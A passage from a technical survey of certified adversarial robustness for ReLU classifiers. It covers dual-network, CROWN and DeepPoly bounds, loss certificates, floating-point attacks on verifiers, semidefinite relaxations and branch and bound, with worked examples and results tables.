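2. Use these limits to sort the layer's units into off, on and unstable, and form the diagonal matrix D₂.
3. Multiply everything in storage by D₂W₂ᵀ, which extends it by one layer. Add new entries for b₂ and for the layer's unstable units.
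4. Read off the limits of the next layer from the stored quantities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next layer's matrices until the limits of the last layer are known.

Step 4 uses the terms of J again. Let ψ be the value of the linear stand-in at x, ν̂₁ the unit's sensitivity to the input, and ν its sensitivity to the earlier unstable units, this time without the reversed sign. The new limits are

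lower limit = ψ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ[−ν]₊,
upper limit = ψ + ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ − Σ ℓ[ν]₊,

where each ℓ in the sums belongs to an earlier unstable unit.

In the example, the third unit's value before the ReLU is z₁ + z₂ − 2.5. Its sensitivity to the inputs is (1, 0), ψ is −2.5, and its sensitivities to the two earlier units are both 0.5. The upper limit is −2.5 + 1 + 2 = 0.5, which matches the linear program and is tighter than the 1.5 from interval arithmetic. The lower limit is −2.5 − 1 = −3.5, which is looser than the −2.5 from both other methods because the fixed lower line z ≥ 0.5ẑ allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. Since this range and the one from interval arithmetic are both valid, a program can keep the tighter of the two upper limits and the tighter of the two lower limits, which gives [−2.5, 0.5] here.

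Every step of the algorithm, including the computation of ℓ and u, is differentiable, so ordinary deep-learning software can backpropagate through the whole bound during training. The main drawback is memory, because the algorithm stores a row for every input coordinate and every unstable unit.

### The same bound by substitution

Weng and colleagues found the same computation without using duality. Their method, Fast-Lin, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

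ẑ·u/(u − ℓ) ≤ max(0, ẑ) ≤ (ẑ − ℓ)·u/(u − ℓ).

It starts from the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer. Each z with a negative coefficient gives way to its upper line, and each z with a positive coefficient gives way to its lower line, so the expression can only fall. Substituting ẑ = Wz + b then turns it into a function of the layer before, and the process continues until only the input remains. In the example, a single round gives

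3.5 − z₁ − z₂ ≥ 3.5 − (x₁ + 2) = 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5.

The input coefficients, −1 and 0, are those of ν̂₁ with the sign reversed. The constant 1.5 is 3.5 minus the charge of 2. Weng and colleagues note that their procedure for the layer bounds coincides with Algorithm 1, although they chose the parallel lines only because these are fast to compute. Salman and colleagues later showed that, in general, substitution with one upper and one lower line per unit matches a backward pass through the dual with the same slopes.

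CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a few months after Fast-Lin, keeps the upper line and lets the lower slope depend on the unit. It minimises the area between the lower line αẑ and the ReLU graph, which is

½[(1 − α)u² + αℓ²].

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN uses α = 1 if u is at least −ℓ, and α = 0 otherwise. A unit that is on over most of its input range therefore gets the line with slope 1, which equals the ReLU wherever the unit is on.

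On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 1,024 units per layer, the adaptive slope raised the average certified radius by 26% over Fast-Lin, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but the average time rose from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds. The adaptive slope takes longer partly because the upper and lower lines are no longer parallel, so a unit's upper and lower limits depend on different matrix products. Fast-Lin can use one product for both.

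*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) derives nearly the same rule from program analysis, which proves properties of software by tracking sets of possible values. Its system, DeepPoly, stores one upper and one lower linear limit for each unit, along with a numerical range. Keeping both lower edges of the triangle would be tighter, but each substitution would have to try both, so a sum of p unstable units would have 2ᵖ lower limits. DeepPoly therefore keeps only the lower edge that leaves the smaller area, or the flat one if the areas are equal.

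Singh and colleagues also describe how to trade precision for speed by stopping substitution at any layer before the input and inserting that layer's numerical ranges. Inserting the ranges without any substitution amounts to interval arithmetic.

The table applies each rule to the altered margin z₁ + z₂ + 0.5, whose true minimum is 0.5.

| Method | Slope α of the lower line | Bound with ℓ = −2, u = 2 |
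|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, Fast-Lin | u/(u − ℓ) | −0.5 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ −ℓ, otherwise 0 | −1.5 |
| DeepPoly | 0 if u ≤ −ℓ, otherwise 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimised slopes | any value from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The gap between CROWN and DeepPoly here comes only from the tie at u = −ℓ. If u were slightly above 2, DeepPoly would choose the rising line too, and its bound would be −1.5. Both rules choose a line by the area of the unit's own enclosure, which indicates little about how the unit's error combines with the errors of other units. They do better than the fixed slope on average but can do worse on a particular margin.

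### Skip connections and other activation functions

Theorem 1 covers networks in which linear maps and ReLUs strictly alternate. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which add a layer's output to the input of a later layer, and some use activation functions other than the ReLU.

Substitution also works for curved activation functions if two straight lines enclose the curve between ℓ and u. For the S-shaped tanh, Zhang and colleagues use the chord between the curve's endpoints and a tangent when the curve bends only one way over this range. If the range spans zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a positive point, which they find by binary search. The lower line is built the same way from the right endpoint and touches the curve at a negative point. Bounding such networks took about 20% longer than bounding ReLU networks.

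Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, generalised the dual network instead. Once every layer's equation has its weights ν, the problem splits into separate minimisations, one for each layer's values. The solution to each involves a conjugate function,

f*(y) = maxₓ (xᵀy − f(x)),

which is the greatest amount by which the linear function with slope y exceeds f. An upper bound on the conjugate is enough for a valid result. Each operation in a network therefore needs only a "dual layer" with two parts: a rule for passing ν backwards and an amount to subtract from the bound. The total is

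J = −ν₁ᵀx − ε‖ν₁‖* − (the sum of all the amounts),

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, which for the ℓ∞ ball is the sum of absolute values.

For a linear layer, the minimum is finite only if ν equals the transposed weight matrix times the value from the layer above. The amount to subtract is then the bias term, and the dual layer adds no error.

For an unstable ReLU, let ν′ be the value from above. The task is to find the smallest value of

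νẑ − ν′·max(0, ẑ)

for ẑ between ℓ and u. The expression consists of two straight pieces, so its minimum lies at ℓ, 0 or u. With ν = ν′·u/(u − ℓ), it equals ℓν at both ends and 0 in the middle. The smallest value is therefore ℓν if ν is positive and 0 if it is not, which is the charge in Theorem 1. The original dual network thus reappears as a special case.

A skip connection runs in reverse in the dual network. If the original network adds an early layer's values to a later layer, the dual network adds the later layer's ν to the early layer's, just as backpropagation does with gradients. Other activation functions can be handled too, such as hardtanh, which clips values to the range from −1 to 1. If a hardtanh unit's input range is [−3, 3], its dual layer halves the ν it receives from the layer above and subtracts half of that ν's absolute value from the bound. Unlike with a ReLU, this subtraction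 occurs whether ν is positive or negative, because clipping creates uncertainty at both ends of the range.

Wong and colleagues combined these pieces in an algorithm called AutoDual, a counterpart to automatic differentiation. For each operation in order, it builds the dual layer from the current activation bounds, then computes the bounds for the next operation. If all the dual layers are linear, one forward sweep is enough for the whole network, as in Algorithm 1. The sweep can skip the bounds of any layer whose dual does not depend on them.

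The tightness of the final bound depends on how closely each dual layer bounds its conjugate, but even a layer with an exact dual can loosen it. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread. Once the network is trained, these are fixed, so the operation is linear and its dual is exact. During training they depend on the whole batch, so treating them as constants, as Wong and colleagues do, is only a heuristic. They found that batch normalisation could help training converge but made the bounds looser, because it centres the values near zero, where more ReLUs are unstable.

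## What exactly is guaranteed, and for which inputs?

The dual network gives a separate margin bound for each incorrect class, but training requires a single upper bound on the loss. Theorem 2 of Wong and Kolter derives this bound from the margin bounds.

### The loss bound

The theorem covers any loss function that is translation-invariant and monotone. A loss is translation-invariant if adding the same number to every class's score leaves it unchanged, and monotone if it never falls when a wrong class's score rises and the true class's score stays the same. Cross-entropy has both properties, as does the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassification and 0 for a correct answer.

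Let J be the vector whose entry Jⱼ is the lower bound on the margin against class j, with a 0 in the true class's own place. Then

maximum over ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + Δ), y) ≤ L(−J, y).

The right-hand side is the loss of an invented list of scores, in which the true class gets 0 and each rival j gets −Jⱼ. The proof starts from the real scores of any input in the ball and changes them into the invented ones:

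1. Subtract the true class's score from every score. Translation invariance keeps the loss the same. The true class now has 0, and each rival has minus its margin.
2. Raise each rival's score to the highest value it takes anywhere in the ball. Because the loss is monotone, it cannot fall.
3. Raise each rival's score again, to −Jⱼ. This is at least as high, because Jⱼ is a lower bound on the margin. Again the loss cannot fall.

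The final scores are the same whichever input the proof started from, so their loss is an upper limit for the whole ball.

In the two-unit example, the cross-entropy is about 0.03 at the centre of the ball, where both hidden units are 0, and 0.20 at the worst input. The dual network gives a guaranteed upper bound of 0.47 over the ball. The theorem's argument works for any valid margin bounds, so interval arithmetic also gives a guaranteed bound, but a looser one of 0.97.

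With two classes, step 2 adds no slack, so the whole gap between 0.20 and 0.47 comes from the triangles. With more classes, step 2 can add slack, because different rival classes may reach their highest scores at different inputs. Suppose a single input x lies between −1 and 1, and the margins against two rivals are 1.5 + x and 1.5 − x. Each margin can fall to 0.5, but the other is then 2.5, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−0.5 + e^−2.5), or about 0.52. Bounding each class separately puts both margins at 0.5 and gives log(1 + 2e^−0.5), or about 0.79, even though this network has no ReLU and both margin bounds are exact.

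The example is robust, even though its loss bound is above log 2. Only a loss below log 2 is enough on its own to prove a correct classification, so certificates use the margin bounds directly. Robustness requires the margin over every other class to stay positive at every input, so checking the classes one at a time gives the same result as checking them together.

### Certificates for labelled examples

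Under Wong and Kolter's Corollary 1, an example is certified if its margin bound against every other class is positive. (Their formula also allows a bound of exactly zero, at which two classes could tie.) The certified error is the share of examples that are not certified. Averaging Theorem 2's bound on the zero-one loss over the examples gives the same number. The certified error may overstate the true robust error but cannot understate it, however the network was trained.

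### A flag for unlabelled inputs

A deployed classifier receives inputs without labels, and an attacker may already have changed some of them. Corollary 2 therefore uses the predicted class in place of the true one. If all the margin bounds for the predicted class are positive, the network gives every input within ε of x the same prediction as x. If an attacker made x by changing an original image by at most ε, that original is one of those inputs, and the network gives it the same class. So x cannot be an adversarial example, meaning a misclassified image made by changing a correctly classified one by at most ε. A system that flags every input without this certificate misses no such example.

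The system also raises false alarms on ordinary inputs near a decision boundary and on safe inputs for which the bound is too loose. An attacker can cause false alarms too. Suppose an image is 0.15 from the boundary and ε is 0.1. The image passes the check if the bound is tight enough, but if an attacker shifts it by 0.1 towards the boundary, it is only 0.05 away and the system flags it, although its class has not changed. To rule this out, the original image would have to be robust at twice the radius.

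### The largest certifiable radius

Wong and Kolter also use the check to find the largest ε at which an image's margin bounds remain non-negative. The certificate only gets harder to obtain as ε grows, so there is a single threshold, which Newton's method found in five or six steps per image. No decision boundary can lie within this ε of the image.

For the two-unit example with a general radius ε, the activation bounds are −2ε and 2ε, and the dual network gives a lower bound on the margin of J = 3.5 − 3ε. This bound certifies the input up to ε ≈ 1.17. The exact lowest margin is 3.5 − 2ε, so the nearest decision boundary is 1.75 away. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 3.5 − 4ε, which certifies the input only up to ε = 0.875.

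In a handwritten-digit classifier with standard training, correctly classified test images had a certified radius of around 0.007. Training on the bound with a target radius of ε = 0.1 raised this to about 0.1. Misclassified images tended to have smaller radii, so a small radius suggests that the prediction may be wrong.

### The first results, from 2018

Wong and Kolter trained networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), human activities recorded by smartphone (HAR), and photographed house numbers (SVHN). The three image networks had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, followed by two fully connected layers. The HAR network had one hidden layer of 500 units.

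| Task | ε | Training | Error on unperturbed inputs | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | standard | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
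| SVHN | 0.01 | standard | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different SVHN figures, 34.52% under PGD and 42.09% certified; those above come from its table of results.)

The true worst-case error on each test set lies between the values in the last two columns, which are 4.11% and 5.82% for the certified MNIST network. Certified training lowered the certified error in all four tasks but raised the ordinary error, by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by more than twelve on Fashion-MNIST.

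The table also gives bounds on how often the flag of Corollary 2 goes off on clean data. The MNIST network classifies 98.20% of test images correctly, and 94.18% are both correct and certified. The flag therefore goes off for the 4.02% that are correct but not certified. It may also go off for some or all of the 1.80% that are misclassified, so the total is between 4.02% and 5.82% of all images. On SVHN, the same reasoning gives between 20.29% and 40.67%, which few applications could tolerate. On the standard MNIST network, the flag would go off for every correctly classified image.

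These results were strong for their time. The only comparable guarantee for MNIST was a certified error of 35%, from a concurrent method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang for two-layer networks. On two-layer networks, Wong and Kolter's method had lower certified error but higher ordinary error. Researchers have since applied certified training to harder images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose test problems include certified networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and for TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, at ε = 1/255.

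### Changes outside the ball

The certificate covers only changes of at most ε to each coordinate. At ε = 0.1, it does not cover brightening every pixel by 0.15, though a person would still recognize the image easily. Wong and Kolter name two attacks that it does not cover: specially made glasses that fooled face recognition, and simple rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. Unintended changes, such as a new camera or worse light, can also exceed the limit. Zhao adds more generally that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply.

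The method works with any convex set that contains the altered inputs, not only a ball around the original image. Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotations by splitting the range of angles into small intervals and enclosing all the rotated images for each interval in a convex set. Somebody must still describe the possible changes in advance, and no such description exists for everything that might happen to a photograph.

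### Stable but wrong predictions

At test time, a certificate guarantees that changes to the input within a given radius would not alter the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. A network that classifies every image as a cat would pass the check at any radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the fraction of test examples that are both certified and correctly classified. Computing it requires labels, so it describes performance on a test set and cannot tell a user whether the prediction for a new input is correct.

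### From the test set to new inputs

A certified error of 5.82% is a proven upper limit on the error rate for the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. For future images from the same source, it is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.4% to 6.3%. It implies very little about images from other sources.

The training objective is similarly limited, because a low average loss bound on the training set covers only those examples. Wong and Kolter state that they do not address generalisation. They mention a method by Sinha and colleagues that offers a generalisation guarantee, but it limits how far the data distribution as a whole may move, and they see no clear way to convert this into a limit on the change to each input. The test-time check partly makes up for this because it runs on the new input itself, so its conclusion about that input holds wherever the input came from.

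### Rounding errors

The theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute slightly different scores from the same weights. Rounding affects the proof through both the network's own calculation and the calculation of the bound.

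Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can produce false proofs. They attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on integer programming. For each image, they reduced the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then found the input in the ball with the lowest margin. That margin was nearly zero, so they added random noise of about 0.0000002 to small patches and kept whatever lowered the margin further, until rounding error changed the classification. They tested 64 images with five common ways of computing a convolution, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 were with the Winograd algorithm, the fastest but least precise of the five.

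Convex enclosures have some protection against rounding errors because they overestimate the range of possible outputs. A relaxation usually cannot certify an image so close to the boundary that rounding matters. When Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, the substitution method with adaptive slopes, on the same MNIST images, it certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions.

This protection fails if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a hidden unit whose maximum value in real arithmetic is exactly zero, so the unit is always off. CROWN merged the earlier layers into a single matrix, calculated that the unit was always off, and certified the network. When the network ran, it computed the layers one after another, and rounding errors pushed the unit slightly above zero, which was enough to change the class. The attack worked with all five ways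 of computing the convolution.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program whose developers proved it correct with Dafny, a software verification tool. The program computes in exact fractions and bounds how fast the network's scores can change with Euclidean distance in the input, but the proof assumes that the network itself does not round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this assumption on the program's MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. False certificates existed for all three, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii used in practice, an attack found no false certificate for any test image.

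Murray then tampered with the weights of the MNIST network, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so cancelling the large values leaves rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual radius. An attack found counterexamples for 24 of these. Similar changes to the other two networks gave 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

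Rounding looks like a small risk at practical radii when users have trained the network themselves in the normal way. A certificate for a network from an untrusted source is much less reliable unless the verifier accounts for rounding.

### What it costs to account for rounding

A tempting repair is to verify a slightly larger ε, or to demand a margin somewhat above zero. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless somebody has proved that the allowance is large enough. They discuss several sound alternatives:

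- exact fractions throughout, which would probably be too slow and would also require the deployed network to compute exactly;
- directed rounding, where the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up;
- quantised networks, whose weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the result to the nearest allowed value removes the error completely.

DeepPoly uses directed rounding and also allows for the network's own rounding errors. These allowances build up from layer to layer, and Murray found that they can eliminate most of the certificates. In real arithmetic, DeepPoly's version for graphics processors proved robustness for 41.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly. With an allowance for 32-bit rounding, the share fell to 3.00%, even though the allowance was still too small to be fully sound. With 64-bit arithmetic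 the loss disappeared, but few networks run at that precision.

Murray's method calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball and requires the margin to exceed this amount as well. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network. The method does not yet cover the ℓ∞ ball.

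Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows why this might matter. Softsign, an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic, decreases in places when a computer evaluates it in 32-bit floating point. General software verifiers can in principle handle such details, but they do not scale well to large networks.

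### Mistakes in the verifier

Even when the theorem is sound, a robustness proof can be wrong if the program that applies the theorem has a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice because, when a verifier declares a hard example robust and nobody can find a counterexample, the claim may be true or the attacks may be too weak. At the 2023 verification competition, a team using the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

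Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known answers to check verifiers. They chose a random point in the ball around an example and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin. They also used adversarial training to make the rest of the ball robust, so that attacks such as PGD would miss the planted point. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for such an example must be wrong. With 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, they found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three leading verifiers.

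The 2026 competition gave 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances in the main track, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

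The organisers also changed how they handle rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the constraints exactly on a fixed reference program before it could overrule a proof. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Some verifiers already do this, but, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a technique built for one verifier cannot test the others.

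## How close are the bounds to the true worst case?

A loose bound is as valid as a tight one, but it certifies fewer robust inputs. The total error in the dual network's bound is the sum of two errors. With fixed slopes, the bound can be lower than the linear program's optimum, and that optimum can be lower than the real network's lowest margin. Better slopes or a solver can remove the first error but not the second.

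### Random networks and trained ones

Measuring the total error requires the true range of the outputs, which is available only for small networks. Wong and Kolter could find it for random networks like the earlier one with four hidden layers, because these have only two inputs, so sample points can densely cover the perturbation ball. For that network, at ε = 0.05, the convex outer approximation is only slightly larger than the true range, while layer-by-layer interval bounds are more than 600 times too wide.

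For networks with random weights, the convex enclosure becomes substantially looser at ε = 0.1 and 0.25. Wong and Kolter warn against reading much into results from random weights, and networks trained on the bound do behave differently. In their handwritten-digit classifier, trained at ε = 0.1, few units remain unstable. More than half of the first hidden layer's units are off over the whole ball for an average example. Most of the second layer's units are always on, and about 90% of the third layer's are always off. The triangular relaxations of the unstable units therefore have little room to add error.

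They also trained their activity-recognition network, which has a single hidden layer, at five radii and attacked each resulting network with the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| ε | Certified error | Error under attack | Gap in points | Error on unperturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.80% | 22.20% | 0.60 | 9.20% |
| 0.1 | 37.09% | 36.62% | 0.47 | 15.74% |
| 0.25 | 64.47% | 64.24% | 0.23 | 47.66% |
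| 0.5 | 67.86% | 67.32% | 0.54 | 47.08% |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0 | 81.80% |

The true worst-case error lies between the error under attack and the certified error, which never differ by more than 0.6 percentage points. This is a favourable case because the network has a single hidden layer, for which interval arithmetic gives exact activation bounds. The bound stays tight even at large radii if the network is trained against it at the same radius, but this training reduces accuracy. At ε = 1 the clean, attack and certified errors are all equal, as they would be for a network that gives every input the same answer, and a tight bound on such a network is useless.

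### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

Salman and colleagues asked how much of the error better optimisation could remove. They solved two linear programs for every hidden unit to get the tightest activation bounds the triangles allow, then solved the final programs for the margins. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. No method that encloses each ReLU separately, including the dual network, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, can give tighter bounds than this procedure.

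For comparison, they ran PGD and an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, which represents the on/off state of each unstable unit with a 0-or-1 variable. The solver had a one-hour time limit, and where it ran out of time, it gave only a range for the true error. The figures below are error rates for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Training | ε | PGD | Exact solver | Best single-unit relaxation | Dual network, fixed slopes |
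|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| certified | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network, solving all the linear programs lowers the certified error by about 10 points. The true error is at most 34.37%, so the certified error is still at least 27 points too high, and no choice of slopes can remove this excess. For the certified network at ε = 0.1, the fixed-slope bound is 3.87 points too high, and solving the linear programs removes only 1.08 of those points.

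The certified network at ε = 0.3 is an exception. Its excess falls from 7.00 points to 0.32, so nearly all of it came from the fixed slopes and the activation bounds they produce. Salman and colleagues give this case less weight because the network already performs poorly, misclassifying 39.22% of unperturbed digits.

They also compared radii on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the relaxations could certify. For certified networks the ratio was below 1.5, and on CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 for every kind of training. Part of each ratio may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples. The table is stronger evidence because the exact solver places a firm limit on the true error.

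The two-unit example from earlier has the same problem on a small scale. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, but the triangles allow 3. Tightening the bound requires either adding constraints that link the units or treating their on and off cases separately.

### Linking units with cuts and products

One kind of link is a cutting plane, or cut, a linear inequality that holds for every activation the network can produce but excludes part of the enclosure. The two extra inequalities that made the earlier bound on z₁ + z₂ exact are cuts. Each cut adds one non-negative weight to the dual problem, so a fast bounding method can use cuts without a linear-programming solver. The hard part is finding a small number of useful cuts.

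Semidefinite relaxations link units through products instead. If a unit has the value ẑ before its ReLU and z afterwards, three conditions describe the ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z(z − ẑ) = 0.

The last condition forces z to be either 0 or ẑ. It is not linear, because it contains products of variables. Let v be the vector containing the number 1, all the inputs and all the activations, and let P = vvᵀ, whose entries are the products of every pair of entries in v. Each condition is linear in the entries of P, but requiring P to be the product of a single vector with itself is not a convex constraint. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. Every matrix of the form vvᵀ satisfies this, because aᵀvvᵀa is the square of aᵀv.

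The benefit is visible in the two-unit example. A ReLU's output equals (ẑ + |ẑ|)/2, so

z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + ½(|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|).

The squares of the two absolute values add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the whole expression is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is the optimum of the semidefinite relaxation. This bound is tighter than 3 because the cross terms 2x₁x₂ and −2x₁x₂ cancel when the squares are added, a connection between the units that is missing from the triangle relaxation. It is still above the exact value of 2 because the constraint on the squares allows both absolute values to equal √2.

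The 2018 method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang achieved a certified error of 35% on MNIST, using a semidefinite bound that handled only fully connected two-layer networks. The formulation with the matrix P followed the same year and extends to deeper networks, but the size of P grows with the square of the number of variables.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation the extra precision requires in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*. Their MNIST network has one hidden layer of 500 units, so the matrix P has 1,285 rows: one for the constant, 784 for the pixels and 500 for the units. At ε = 0.1, at most 90.00% of the test images can be robust, because PGD attacks succeed on the rest.

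| Relaxation | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 minutes |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 329 minutes |

Maleki and colleagues designed the second-order cone relaxation as a compromise. It keeps the triangles and adds stand-ins for only a few products, at most 32 per hidden layer in the baseline setting. For a selected pair p and q, the square of the stand-in for pq must be no larger than the product of the stand-ins for p² and q². This makes a 2 × 2 piece of P positive semidefinite without requiring this of the whole matrix. A scoring rule picks products that involve unstable units with wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin.

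Results on this network probably favor the semidefinite method, because the network was trained with a semidefinite bound as a penalty. But the advantage of the cone constraints over the linear relaxation also appears on a network with standard training and two hidden layers, where the linear method certifies no images at ε = 0.04 and the cone relaxation still certifies 60.00% at ε = 0.10.

Much of the time spent on semidefinite programs goes to rival classes that a faster method could have ruled out. Maleki and colleagues therefore try the linear relaxation first for each class, then the cone relaxation, and solve a semidefinite program only if both fail. Together with a faster procedure for the semidefinite step, this cut the average time per image from 329 to 45 minutes and left the certified accuracy unchanged at 86.15%.

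In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) cover all rival classes with a single program. They add one variable per class, which equals 1 for the class that comes closest to winning and 0 for the others, and relax these variables along with the rest. For a network with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, their method took 2,091 seconds per image. An earlier semidefinite method that treats each class separately took 92,776 seconds for a single image.

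These are still small problems. The CIFAR-100 network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the 121 certificates hold for ε = 0.001. The single program is not always tighter than the earlier method. On one MNIST network it certified 25 of 96 correctly classified images, while the earlier method certified 41. Boyer and colleagues save time by removing always-on units from the program, which loosens some constraints. They also note that semidefinite relaxations get looser as networks get deeper.

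### Branch and bound on the two-unit example

Branch and bound keeps the easily computed triangles but applies them to smaller problems. It picks an unstable unit and considers two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In each case the unit is linear and needs no triangle. If the bound proves the property in both cases, the property holds for the whole ball. If a case remains unproven, the method splits another unit within that case.

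If the margin in the example were 2.5 − (z₁ + z₂) instead of 3.5 − (z₁ + z₂), the true lowest margin would be 0.5. The triangle relaxation would give a lower bound of −0.5, so the proof would fail without branching.

Split the first unit. If it is off, z₁ = 0, and the second unit's triangle allows at most 2, so the sum is at most 2. If it is on, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the second unit's upper edge gives

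z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

The relaxation reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second unit actually outputs 0 but its triangle relaxation still allows 1. Splitting one unit into its active and inactive cases leaves the bound for the ball at 3, because that bound is the worse of the two cases.

We now split the second unit as well, but only in the open case. The sum is 2x₁ if both units are on and x₁ + x₂ if the second is off, and it is at most 2 either way.

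| Case | Largest sum allowed | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | −0.5 |
| First unit off | 2 | 0.5 |
| First unit on | 3 | −0.5 |
| First unit on, second off | 2 | 0.5 |
| First unit on, second on | 2 | 0.5 |

The three finished cases cover the whole ball, and the bound is now exact. The second unit did not need to be split when the first was off, because the margin was already positive there. Skipping splits like this makes the method practical. If a verifier has to split all n unstable units, it produces 2ⁿ cases, about a million for 20 units and 10¹⁵ for 50.

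The number of cases depends heavily on how tight the bound is. Boyer and colleagues argue that the fast linear bounds in most current tools are often weak and so cause excessive branching. A tighter bound would close cases earlier but take longer to compute for each one.

It also depends on how many units are unstable, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, uses this to make verification problems harder by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing the network's output on any input. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the exact solver finished within its one-hour limit on the certified networks but not on networks with standard or adversarial training.

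### α,β-CROWN

The strongest verifier in recent competitions, α,β-CROWN, combines most of these ideas. It can first run a PGD attack, since a counterexample settles the question. If the attack finds nothing, it computes linear bounds by substitution, as CROWN does, and improves them by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines (the α in its name) with gradient ascent. Ladner and colleagues report that it optimises the slopes for the hidden layers' bounds together with those for the final bound.

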